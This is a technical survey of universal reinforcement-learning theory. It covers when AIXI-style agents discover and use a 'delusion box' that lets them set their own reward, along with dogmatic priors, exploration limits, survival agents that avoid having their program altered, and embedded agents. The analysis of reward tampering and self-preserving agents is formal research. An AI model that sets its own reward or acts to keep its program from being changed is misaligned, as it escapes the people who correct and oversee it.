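The number of tests the agent needs depends on luck. Nine successes in a row are enough to reach odds of 2:1, and a real box produces them with probability 63%. One failure among the first nine tests cancels the gain from more than three successes, so the agent then needs at least 13 tests. With a real box, the chance of reaching 2:1 within 13 tests is about 87%.

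If there is no box, the odds fall by about 1.2 bits per test on average. Ten tests with five matches would reduce them from 1:99 to about 1:400,000. A lucky run can still mislead the agent, but only if the likelihood ratio reaches 198. By Doob's inequality, the probability that this ever happens without a box is at most 1/198, or about 0.5%, even if the agent keeps testing for as long as it likes and stops as soon as the results look convincing.

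Odds of 2:1 correspond to a belief of two thirds, which is Ring and Orseau's threshold for a reward-seeking agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step without the box. An unreliable box raises that threshold slightly. If a command to set the reward to 1 works only 95% of the time, constant use of the box is worth at least 0.95 · P instead of P, and their comparison gives

P > 1 / (1.95 − r)

For r = 0.5 this is 0.690, which the agent just passes after twelve successes and one failure. If r is 0.95 or more, no belief satisfies the condition.

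### Classes with free parameters

An agent would not normally know in advance that a box obeys exactly 95% of commands. Let the class contain boxes of every reliability from 0 to 1, with the prior weight spread evenly. The class then competes through its average likelihood. After s successes and f failures, this is

s! · f! / (s + f + 1)!

The first command provides no evidence, because boxes from this class obey it half the time on average, and environments without a box also match it half the time. After 19 successes and one failure, the average likelihood for the class is 1/420, about an eighth of the likelihood for a box known to be 95% reliable. If the agent starts from odds of 1:99, its belief reaches 0.962, compared with 0.995 for the box of known reliability.

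Not knowing the reliability therefore reduces the evidence for a real box by about 3 bits after 20 tests, and by about 6.4 bits after 1,900 successes and 100 failures. The evidence grows in proportion to the number of tests, while the reduction grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the agent still reaches its conclusion, but later.

Averaging also avoids a problem with the exclusion rule. After many tests, some reliability close to the true one almost always fits the results slightly better than the true one does. This advantage eventually exceeds any fixed factor, so a rule that compares each reliability with the best-fitting one will exclude the true one. For compact infinite families, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states, Sunehag and Hutter therefore also keep every environment within a certain distance of one that passes the test. This distance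 shrinks slowly enough that the true environment stays included with a chosen probability.

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove that universal prediction includes averages of this kind for a broad range of models. They study the Solomonoff distribution M, the universal prior's probability for a string that does not depend on actions. Their models have a parameter θ, such as the reliability of a box. The average likelihood Zₙ is the probability that the model gives to n observations, averaged over the prior for θ.

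Their main construction is a single machine that works for data of any length. It chooses θ gradually and at random, one small region inside another. At step t the region is small enough that the logarithm of the next observation's probability is off by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the probability that the machine produces the data differs from Zₙ by a factor of at most e^(π²/6), or about 5.2. The universal machine can run this one, so

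M(data) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) · e^(−π²/6) · Zₙ

where ℓ is the length of the machine's code in bits. Neither ℓ nor the factor of 5.2 depends on the data or on n.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the model meets certain smoothness conditions, Troiani and Murfet obtain

−ln M(data) ≤ n · L + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded in probability

L is the average loss per observation of the best parameter value, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that value gave the observation. The learning coefficient λ measures how much the model's flexibility adds to the total loss, and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters and m is 1. For a regular model with one parameter, the added loss is ½ ln n, which agrees with the increase of about 3.4 bits between 20 and 2,000 tests.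 In a singular model, many parameter values can give the same predictions, and λ replaces the count of parameters. The theorem also requires every possible observation to have a probability above some fixed minimum, so it would cover reliabilities from 1% to 99% but not from 0% to 100%.

Under the bound, M gives the data at least a certain probability, but other programs may fit the data as well as those in the box class, so the bound alone does not establish a high posterior for that class. The bound also concerns passive sequences. Troiani and Murfet explicitly set aside the chronological semimeasures used in reinforcement learning, in which observations depend on earlier actions. We could still apply their result to a list of successes and failures if every command had the same independent chance of working. A box that wears out with use, or that does not respond to certain commands, would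 not meet this condition.

### Noise and the knowledge-seeking agent

Chance causes a more serious problem for an agent that seeks knowledge by minimising ρ(h). In deterministic environments, ρ(h) falls only when an observation rules out an environment. Suppose instead that a coin is fair in every environment. Each flip halves ν(h) for every ν and therefore halves ρ(h), but no posterior changes. Ten flips reduce ρ(h) by a factor of 1,024, but the agent learns nothing about its environment from them.

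Aslanides and colleagues trace this to the terms w(ν) · ν(o | ha) that make up the agent's prediction. The weight w(ν) expresses the agent's uncertainty about which environment is true, and ν(o | ha) expresses the noise within that environment. An agent that seeks only observations with low overall probability cannot separate the two. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) likewise concludes that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from telling environments apart.

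Hibbard observes that the argument that this agent will avoid constant use of the delusion box may also fail if box programs can generate random observations. Suppose the agent is sure it has a box and can order it to output ten random bits. This leaves an average of 1/1,024 of ρ(h), the lowest average possible for a 10-bit observation. The inner environment can match this average only if its output is completely unpredictable to the agent. If there is any regularity to learn, an agent that looks one step ahead prefers the random bits. A pseudorandom program would not have this effect, since an ideal agent can work out its output in advance.

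### Expected information gain

Orseau et al. replace −ρ(h) with a utility that depends on changes in the posterior. Their agent, KL-KSA, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, seeks as much information as possible about which environment is true. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes the agent's information gain as the divergence between its beliefs about environments after an observation and its beliefs before. Aslanides and colleagues define the gain as the reduction in the entropy of those beliefs.

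The two definitions can disagree about a single observation. If belief in one of two environments falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so the second definition records a loss. The first records a gain of 0.74 bits, because the agent's beliefs have changed considerably. Averaged over the possible observations, however, the two are equal, so they recommend the same actions. The expected gain from action a is

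sum over ν of (posterior of ν) · D(ν, ρ)

where D(ν, ρ) is the divergence between the probabilities that ν gives to the next observation and the agent's own. If every environment gives the same probabilities, each divergence is zero and the agent expects to learn nothing, however unpredictable the observation is.

Comparing four possible actions, each with a one-bit result, shows the difference. The test of the unreliable box assumes a current belief of 0.5.

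| Action | Average share of ρ(h) left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Test the unreliable box | 0.601 | 0.205 bits |
| Observe a bit on which two equally probable deterministic environments disagree | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Overwrite a bit using a box known to be reliable | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that minimises ρ(h) rates the coin and the third action equally, and both above the box test. KL-KSA ranks the third action first and the box test second, and assigns no value to the coin.

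Orseau et al. define KL-KSA for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior, focusing on the class of all computable ones. They show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which is much stronger than merging, since merging covers only the agent's actual policy. They also show that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and they report that it behaves as expected in a variety of toy experiments. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* states that both KL-KSA and the older entropy-seeking agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. It adds that both may fail to seek knowledge if the agent's probabilities add up to less than 1 and are not rescaled.

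The abstract of Orseau et al.'s paper does not mention delusion boxes, but under the definition of information gain, the argument against constant overwriting holds again. Once KL-KSA is certain it has a reliable box, overwriting an observation with random bits has an expected gain of zero, just like overwriting it with a constant. The agent therefore prefers to observe the inner environment, even if the box can generate noise, as long as the remaining environments differ in what they predict the inner environment will output.

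## Whether the agent ever gathers the evidence

An agent gets evidence about a delusion box only by sending programs other than the identity. Ring and Orseau assume in their footnote that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be "as high as needed". They cite a 2010 paper by Orseau for the proof technique behind this assumption. In that paper, however, Orseau showed that AIXI can stop exploring for good.

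### How exploration can end

Hutter had conjectured that in every computable environment, AIXI's average shortfall from the best possible performance would shrink to zero. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that Orseau refuted this for every Bayesian agent whose prior is fixed in advance. The key idea was that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments after some histories.

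A simplified version of the argument needs only two actions. In environment q₁, action 1 always pays a reward of 1/2 and action 0 always pays nothing. The agent adds up its rewards over the next m steps. Suppose that after some history it believes with probability 1 − ε that the environment will behave like q₁ from now on, whatever the agent does. It can then compare two kinds of plan:

- Repeating action 1 is worth at least (1 − ε) · m/2.
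- A plan that begins with action 0 is worth at most (1 − ε) · (m − 1)/2 + ε · m.

The first value is larger whenever ε < 1 / (2m + 1). For m = 100, the agent prefers action 1 once its belief exceeds 200/201, or about 99.5%.

That preference is permanent. The agent takes action 1 and receives 1/2, as q₁ predicts, so every environment that behaves like q₁ remains consistent with the observations. Their share of the weight therefore cannot fall, and the agent chooses action 1 at every later step.

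Now let q₂ be an environment that matches q₁ up to the step when the agent's belief passed the threshold, and gives reward 1 for action 0 from then on. The agent observes exactly what it would in q₁, so it makes the same choices. It receives 1/2 per step forever when it could have had 1. No observation contradicts q₂, but its weight is too small to make action 0 worth trying.

A universal prior can give q₁ 99.9% of the weight from the start, so the high belief in q₁ need not come from exploration. An agent with this prior and m = 100 never takes action 0.

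*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a Bayesian agent that explores at first and then stops. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step onwards, or gives 0 forever. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 giving 0 forever and 1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1/2 has value 0.5.

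Trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. The probability that action 1 will ever pay is now only 1/103. Another try is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than the 0.5 the agent gets from action 0, so it never tries action 1 again. Repeating the calculation for other steps shows that one failed try at step 9 or later ends exploration. If action 1 starts to give reward after that, the agent never finds out.

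### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau apply Orseau's technique to a fifth kind of agent, the survival agent, in a setting where the environment can rewrite the agent's program. This agent has utility 1 at each step where its program is still the original, and 0 otherwise. In Statement 5, they claim that it will stop exploring in some environments.

Their example is an environment q_A in which action 1 leaves the program alone, while action 0 deletes it for one step and then restores it. They argue that once the agent's belief in q_A is high enough, it will never take action 0 again. They don't compute this threshold, but the comparison used for q₁ gives one. An agent that looks m steps ahead loses one unit of utility by taking action 0 in q_A, so it avoids action 0 once its belief in q_A exceeds m / (m + 1), which is about 99% for m = 100.

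While the survival agent repeats action 1 in q_A, it already has the maximum utility, so unlike the agent in q₂, it isn't missing a better reward. But it can still lose by not exploring. Suppose the true environment behaves like q_A up to step 5,000, then permanently deletes the program at step 10,000 unless the agent has taken action 0 at least once between those steps. An agent that has given up action 0 will be deleted without warning. Ring and Orseau point out more generally that an agent that stops exploring may miss information that matters for its utility.

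### What the footnote supports

Ring and Orseau therefore rely on exploration in one part of their paper and argue in another that it can end. The two are compatible if the footnote states a condition, not a prediction. Orseau's technique starts from a history after which the agent's belief is as high as needed, then works out what the agent will do. Used this way, it supports the claim that a reward-seeking agent will use the box if its belief exceeds 1 / (2 − r), but it gives no reason to expect that the belief will rise that high.

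The same technique shows how an agent can fail to find a box. In the example of q₁, let action 1 stand for the identity program and action 0 for a program that sets the reward to 1. If there is no box, an agent that sends the second program loses its usual reward of 1/2 for that step. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead and is more than 99.5% sure there is no box will never send that program, and its belief in a box will never rise. If it has never sent the program before, the true environment could have contained a box from the start.

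### The dogmatic prior

The agent may also fail to explore because of what it expects untried actions to do. AIXI learns on-policy, so it may never correct those expectations. Leike and Hutter use this to construct a "dogmatic prior", which can make AIXI follow any computable policy π.

The prior gives weight ε/2 to an ordinary universal mixture ξ, where ε is a small positive number, and 1/2 to the environment ν described earlier, which imitates ξ until the agent deviates from π and then gives zero reward forever. The posterior of ν therefore stays at 1 / (1 + ε) for as long as the agent obeys. A deviation can bring reward only if ν is false, so it is worth at most

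ε / (1 + ε)

AIXI expects less than ε from deviating from π, so it follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience would end its rewards, and it will follow a policy that yields barely more than a hundredth of the maximum. Leike and Hutter add that for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the behaviour of AIXI under some universal prior.

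The policy could even take a useless action every tenth step forever, so a universal prior can cause too much exploration as well as too little.

A prior can keep an agent from testing for a delusion box without dictating anything else the agent does. For every environment q, let q′ be an environment that behaves like q while the agent sends only the identity program, but gives zero reward forever once the agent sends any other program. Suppose the prior gives each q′ 100 times the weight of q. Since q and q′ behave identically as long as the agent sends only the identity program, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 during that time.

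After a million steps, such an agent may predict the inner environment perfectly and choose its inner actions well, but it will still assign a probability of 100/101 to the hypothesis that sending any other program would end its rewards. The expected value of testing is at most 1/101, so the agent never tests as long as it expects more than that from its ordinary actions. Even if every surviving ordinary environment has a box, the posterior probability of the box class can't exceed 1/101.

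A ratio of 100 to 1 is higher than necessary to keep most agents from testing. If the punishing versions have R times the weight of the ordinary ones, a test is worth at most 1 / (1 + R). An agent that always expects at least 0.5 from its ordinary actions will therefore never test if R is greater than 1.

In an ordinary programming language, the punishing version of a program is longer than the program itself, so it usually has less weight. A similar addition makes an environment give the maximum reward forever after the first non-identity program, which would encourage testing. Universality doesn't determine which of the two additions is shorter. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory because its behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine, and no theorem limits how much this choice can matter.

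### When a test is worth its cost

An agent without such fears may decide to test for the box because the information could raise its later reward. As before, P is its belief in the box and r its expected reward per step without it, but c is now the total reward lost in a failed test. A successful test gains 1 − r at each of the m steps in the horizon, including the step of the test, so testing pays when

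P · m · (1 − r) > (1 − P) · c

or, solving for the horizon,

m > (1 − P) · c / (P · (1 − r))

With P = 0.01 and r = 0.5, if a failed test loses the agent one step's ordinary reward (c = 0.5), the horizon m must exceed 99 steps. If it loses the agent a full reward of 1, m must exceed 198. For an agent with geometric discounting, 1 / (1 − γ) replaces m, so a horizon of 99 corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 0.99.

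The table gives the minimum horizon for other values, when a failed test costs one step's ordinary reward.

| Belief in the box | Horizon if r = 0.5 | Horizon if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 2^(−20) | 1,048,575 | 9,437,175 |

These beliefs are far below Ring and Orseau's threshold, which is 0.667 for r = 0.5. An agent with a long enough horizon will check for a box even if it thinks one is very unlikely. It won't delay the check, since waiting shortens the time it could use the box and doesn't reduce what it gives up to run the test.

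The agent also has to know what to test. If a belief of 0.01 is spread evenly over ten programs, any of which might be the one that raises the reward, each test has only a 0.001 chance of success and needs a horizon of about a thousand steps to be worthwhile. But a very young agent may have no reason to expect less reward from other programs than from the identity. Testing then sacrifices no expected reward, and the agent may discover the box by accident, perhaps only because a fixed ordering breaks ties between actions.

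Lattimore and Hutter consider agents whose horizon grows with age. One of their discount functions gives step k the weight 1 / (k(k + 1)), so for an agent at step t, the next reward makes up 1 / (t + 1) of the value of the whole future. With P = 0.01 and r = 0.5, such an agent becomes willing to test for the box once t exceeds 98.

Patience doesn't help if a failed test could do permanent damage. Let K be the agent's belief in environments where the test would reduce its reward to zero forever. The expected loss now includes K · r · m, which grows with the horizon just as the expected gain does. For long horizons, testing pays only if

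P · (1 − r) > K · r

With r = 0.5, the agent gathers the evidence only if it thinks a box (probability P) is more likely than permanent punishment (probability K). If P = 0.01 and K = 0.005, the minimum horizon rises from 99 to 197 steps. If K is also 0.01, no horizon is long enough. With r = 0.9, P has to be more than nine times K, because the agent has more to lose and less to gain.

### Agents that keep exploring

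An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between the value it achieves and the best value possible from its current position goes to zero. Orseau proved this for the knowledge-seeking agent. Lattimore and Hutter also define a weak standard, under which the gap has to go to zero only on average over time, so an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare.

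For the class of all deterministic computable environments, they prove that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard under any computable discount function. Their proof uses an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal policy must eventually avoid long runs of "down", because a long run would pull its value well below 1/2. They then build a second environment in which a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1. The policy never makes that run, so it never discovers the difference and falls short of the optimal value by at least 1/4. A delusion box that responded only after a long series of apparently useless commands could go unnoticed in the same way.

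They also prove that no computable policy meets even the weak standard in this class. Under the discount function 1 / (k(k + 1)), no policy at all meets it. The growing horizon that makes an agent willing to give up reward for a test also makes exploration harder to complete, because the agent may have to explore for longer and longer stretches to find what matters to it.

With geometric discounting, by contrast, some incomputable agents do explore enough. Lattimore and Hutter describe one, and Cohen and colleagues review three more.

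| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | At step n, starts a burst of about log n random actions with probability 1/n | Weak |
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again | Weak |
| BayesExp | Explores in bursts while the expected information gain is above a falling threshold | Weak |
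| Inq | Explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain over various periods | Strong |

Inq can meet the strong standard because its choices are random. Its chance of starting a long stretch of exploration at any given moment can be close to zero, which keeps its expected reward near the optimum, but it can still start such stretches again and again.

Lattimore and Hutter's agent lists all deterministic computable environments and plans with the first one that its history hasn't contradicted. It moves down the list with each contradiction and never passes the true environment, so it eventually settles on one candidate. If the best plan for that candidate were much worse than the best plan for the true environment, following the better plan for some fixed number of steps, h, would contradict the candidate. With two actions to choose from, a burst of random actions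 matches those h steps with probability 2^(−h). The agent makes infinitely many bursts when they are needed, so with probability 1 one of them would remove the candidate. Exploration takes up very few of the agent's steps. If log means the natural logarithm, the agent starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps, with roughly a hundred random actions in total.

Any agent that meets one of these standards in a class that includes environments with a box must end up using the box, if it has one and its ordinary reward stays below the maximum. With a working box, the best possible value is 1. Suppose the agent can't get more than r per step in any other way. If it achieves a value V, the share of steps at which it leaves its reward alone, with each step weighted by the discount, is at most

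(1 − V) / (1 − r)

For V = 0.99 and r = 0.5, this is 2%. Under the strong standard the share goes to zero, and under the weak standard it goes to zero on average. For these agents, Ring and Orseau's conclusion about reward-seeking holds without the assumption in their footnote. The agent doesn't have to come to believe in the box class, since it may be planning with a rival environment that happens to respond to the same commands.

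Thompson sampling is the clearest example of why a dogmatic prior does not stop such an agent. The agent draws one environment and ignores all the others while acting on it. Suppose again that punishing versions have 100 times the weight of ordinary environments, and that every ordinary environment not yet ruled out has a box. The agent will draw an ordinary environment about once in 101 intervals and use the box as though it were certain that the box existed. If the box works, this observation rules out all the punishing versions at once. AIXI with the same beliefs would never try the box, because it averages over all the environments.

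BayesExp and Inq are Bayesian agents that reach the box differently, by seeking information about their environment. Their beliefs about the effects of every sequence of actions become approximately accurate, so they learn what a non-identity program does even if they never had a particular reason to expect a higher reward from it.

Simple random exploration is not always sufficient. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about opportunities that arise only rarely. For example, suppose the agent can make a lasting change to its reward only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The chance that it explores at any of these steps from step 1,024 onwards is at most

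1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512

Lattimore and Hutter believe that AIXI would meet the weak standard if it had an exploration component like the one in their own agent, but they do not prove this.

### The danger of trying everything

Both standards compare an agent with the best it can do from its current position, so an agent in a trap where every action yields zero reward counts as optimal. If the punishing environment is the true one, Thompson sampling will eventually draw an environment with a box, send a command, and lose all future reward without violating its guarantee.

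Cohen and colleagues prove that this danger is general. They call an event accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps reaching recognisable situations in which some fixed computable plan would bring the event about within k steps with at least some fixed positive probability. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in an environment where it cannot secure near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or is not accessible infinitely often. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, their term for being unable to destroy itself. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents and events that remain accessible at a positive fraction of steps.

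The proof relies on a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan again and again. Suppose the agent carried out some plan only n times, despite unlimited opportunities to repeat it. A computable environment could match the true one until the plan was carried out once more, and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. If each execution of a dangerous plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 executions and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

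A reliable delusion box violates one condition of the theorem, because an agent that has found it can use it to secure the maximum reward forever and has nothing more to gain from exploring. But Cohen and colleagues state that all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and Thompson sampling, try everything even where the condition fails. A box that carries out only 95% of commands doesn't violate the condition, provided the ordinary reward stays below some limit less than 1.

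The requirement that makes these agents find the box also makes them try whatever might destroy them. Given their result, Cohen and colleagues say it seems reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be giving up something enormous.

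Whether such caution is reasonable depends on the prior. The child had good evidence about falling, but an agent with a dogmatic prior has no evidence for its belief that testing is dangerous, and none of its later observations will correct that belief. An agent might avoid a box because it has learned that tampering tends to be dangerous, or because of the language in which its prior was written. The choice is the same, and in both cases AIXI's decision rule maximises expected reward under the agent's beliefs.

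Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a trusted human. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose the action when the expected information gain is high. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor if Mentee's horizon is bounded, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

Mentee does not need to try everything, but it may still test for a delusion box. A mentor who always sends the identity program gives it no evidence about whether a box exists. When Mentee chooses for itself, however, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. Suppose it assigns the box a probability of 0.01, expects a reward of 0.5 per step and has a horizon of 200 steps. It would then find a test worthwhile if it expected to lose only one step's reward when the test failed.

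## When the agent is part of the environment

Mentee, like every agent so far except the survival agent, acts on its environment from outside. Its hypotheses take its actions as input and don't have to predict them, and nothing in the environment can alter its history. In the real world, other machines may predict what a machine will do, and its surroundings can change its memory. Elimination then no longer ensures that the true environment remains among the agent's hypotheses, because that environment may have had no weight to begin with or may conflict with a false record.

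### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program or, when chance is involved, a distribution that an algorithm can approximate from below. AIXI itself is outside this class of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that no algorithm can find AIXI's choices, even in the limit. A version that accepts actions within a fixed margin of the best is computable in the limit, but it is still outside the class.

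AIXI's incomputability causes no difficulty while the environment only receives AIXI's actions, because a program doesn't have to compute its own input. But an environment that contains a second AIXI, or a machine that predicts the first one and responds to the prediction, is not among the hypotheses, so its prior weight is zero. This violates the condition game theorists call a "grain of truth", which requires each player's beliefs to give some weight to what the other players actually do.

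A constructed game shows how easily the condition fails. Anna and Ben repeatedly show heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each believes that the other always shows heads or always shows tails, with probability 1/2 each. In round 1 both show heads. Each infers that the other always will, so in round 2 Anna shows heads and Ben shows tails. Anna has now observed heads and then tails, which rules out both of her hypotheses. Ben's remaining hypothesis fits what he has observed, but it is false because Anna was responding to him.

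Adding each player's actual policy to the other's list may not help, because a longer list changes the player's beliefs and so its best policy, and the new policy may again be missing from the opponent's list. To solve this, the set of hypotheses must already contain the best responses to beliefs over that set.

### Beliefs when every hypothesis is false

Without realizability, the total weight of deterministic hypotheses no longer has a positive lower limit, and the posterior of a class may alternate forever. When hypotheses involve chance, a false one can survive indefinitely. For this case, the statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if the samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, then under certain regularity conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

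The hypothesis closest to the truth can still be wrong about whether there is a delusion box. Suppose a real box obeys 70% of one-bit commands, but the agent considers only a box that obeys 95% and an environment without a box, which matches half of the commands by chance. The divergence from the truth is 0.47 bits for the 95% box and 0.12 bits for the environment without one. The log-odds of a box therefore fall by about 0.35 bits per test on average, and the agent becomes certain that there is no box. The agent would reach the opposite conclusion only if the real box obeyed more than 78% of commands.

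If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may not settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 or that it is 3/4, and gives them equal prior weight. Each head multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After h heads and t tails the odds are 3^(h − t), which swing arbitrarily far toward each hypothesis as the tosses continue.

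Berk's result does not apply directly to an agent that interacts with its environment. The agent's observations need not be independent, and their distribution depends on its actions, which depend on its beliefs. In the following example, two false hypotheses, X and Y, give the wrong probability for a reward of 1.

| Environment | Chance of reward after action 0 | Chance of reward after action 1 |
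|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An agent that looks one step ahead and favours X takes action 1. It receives the reward only half of the time, as Y predicts, so the odds move towards Y by an average of 0.74 bits per step. Once it favours Y, it takes action 0, and the odds move back towards X at the same rate, so the agent keeps switching between the two hypotheses. An agent that always took action 1 would become certain of Y, and one that always took action 0 would become certain of X. Which hypothesis is closest depends on the actions, so a theorem about one fixed distribution can't identify it in advance. An infinite list of hypotheses may also have no closest member, only better and better approximations.

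The earlier bound on μ(h) / ρ(h) still holds if any false hypothesis ν replaces μ, whatever produced the history. If ν has weight 2^(−50), the agent's total prediction loss, −log₂ ρ(h), exceeds that of ν by at most 50 bits. AIXI therefore predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis even when all of them are false. This guarantee covers only predictions for the actions AIXI takes, and it does not ensure that the best hypothesis is right about the box.

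### Predicting actions and observations together

The most direct way to put the agent inside its own model is to predict its actions by the same rules as its observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and observations, a₁o₁a₂o₂…. To plan, it uses the probability of each observation given the history and the next action, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

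In joint AIXI, the agent's own action counts as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. In the first, there is a delusion box and the agent sends a box command 90% of the time. In the second, there is no box and the agent sends such a command 10% of the time. Sending the command raises joint AIXI's belief in the box from 50% to 90% before it observes the result. Ordinary AIXI's belief would stay at 50% until it observed the result.

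Joint AIXI still does not satisfy realizability, because it selects the best action instead of drawing one from its predictive distribution, and the resulting behaviour falls outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they assume an adversary chooses them.

Their test case is an environment that returns each action as the next observation, like program B in the first toy example. Using a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict the copied bit reliably. The probability it assigns to that bit keeps dropping at least some fixed amount below 1, so the probability of the whole run of observations goes to zero. For example, a hundred predictions at 0.9 each would reduce the probability of the run to about 0.00003.

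An adversary can't do this to ordinary AIXI, because AIXI's hypotheses include the copying environment, which gives the observations probability 1 whatever the actions are. The probability that the mixture assigns to the observations therefore never falls below that environment's prior weight. The adversary's sequence must be incomputable, since joint AIXI would learn a computable one.

In deterministic environments, the failure disappears if the agent rescales its probabilities at each step to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled probability of the correct observation then goes to 1 for any sequence of actions, provided the environment keeps producing observations. The probability of the wrong bit therefore becomes negligible relative to that of the right one, so without rescaling, nearly all of the shortfall from 1 must come from the weight joint AIXI keeps giving to programs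 that produce no further output.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling works when environments involve chance, but leave the question open. Their positive theorem gives no rate of learning. They also don't know how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions, because its policy may never produce the adversarial sequences. The negative theorem therefore doesn't show that a deployed joint AIXI would fail to learn how its box responds.

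They also describe a mixture that includes the same joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on observations. It gives every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI's mixture does, so an adversary's actions can't defeat the new mixture in the copying environment.

### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles restore realizability by enlarging the class of hypotheses. An oracle is an idealised device that answers questions no algorithm can. An ordinary oracle cannot answer every question about machines that use it, because such a machine could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

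A machine queries the oracle to check whether some machine M, given input h, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may use the same oracle. Suppose M queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Neither fixed answer can be correct. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the threshold at which the definition allows a random answer.

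M may also run forever. If it outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may treat M's probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. This makes the probabilities of the two outputs add up to 1, but the choice does not depend on how simple M is.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used such an oracle to define a reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are machines with access to the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that this class of hypotheses contains the Bayesian agents defined over it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the result for every prior that an algorithm can approximate from below. An environment containing other agents of this kind can therefore have positive weight in the prior, and the usual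 guarantees about prediction apply again.

Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has a randomised algorithm that improves its answer the longer it runs, a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and they think it is unclear how the model would treat an agent that improves its own code.

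The repair does not solve the exploration problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give an example of a Bayesian agent that still plays suboptimally. If the agents use Thompson sampling instead, their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

All the agents must use the same oracle, since different oracles may answer the same question differently. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find this assumption hard to justify, but speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

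### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps one mixture of possible environments and another of possible policies. Unlike AIXI, which plans all its future actions, Self-AIXI optimises only its next action at each step. It chooses the one with the highest expected value, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its policy mixture predicts.

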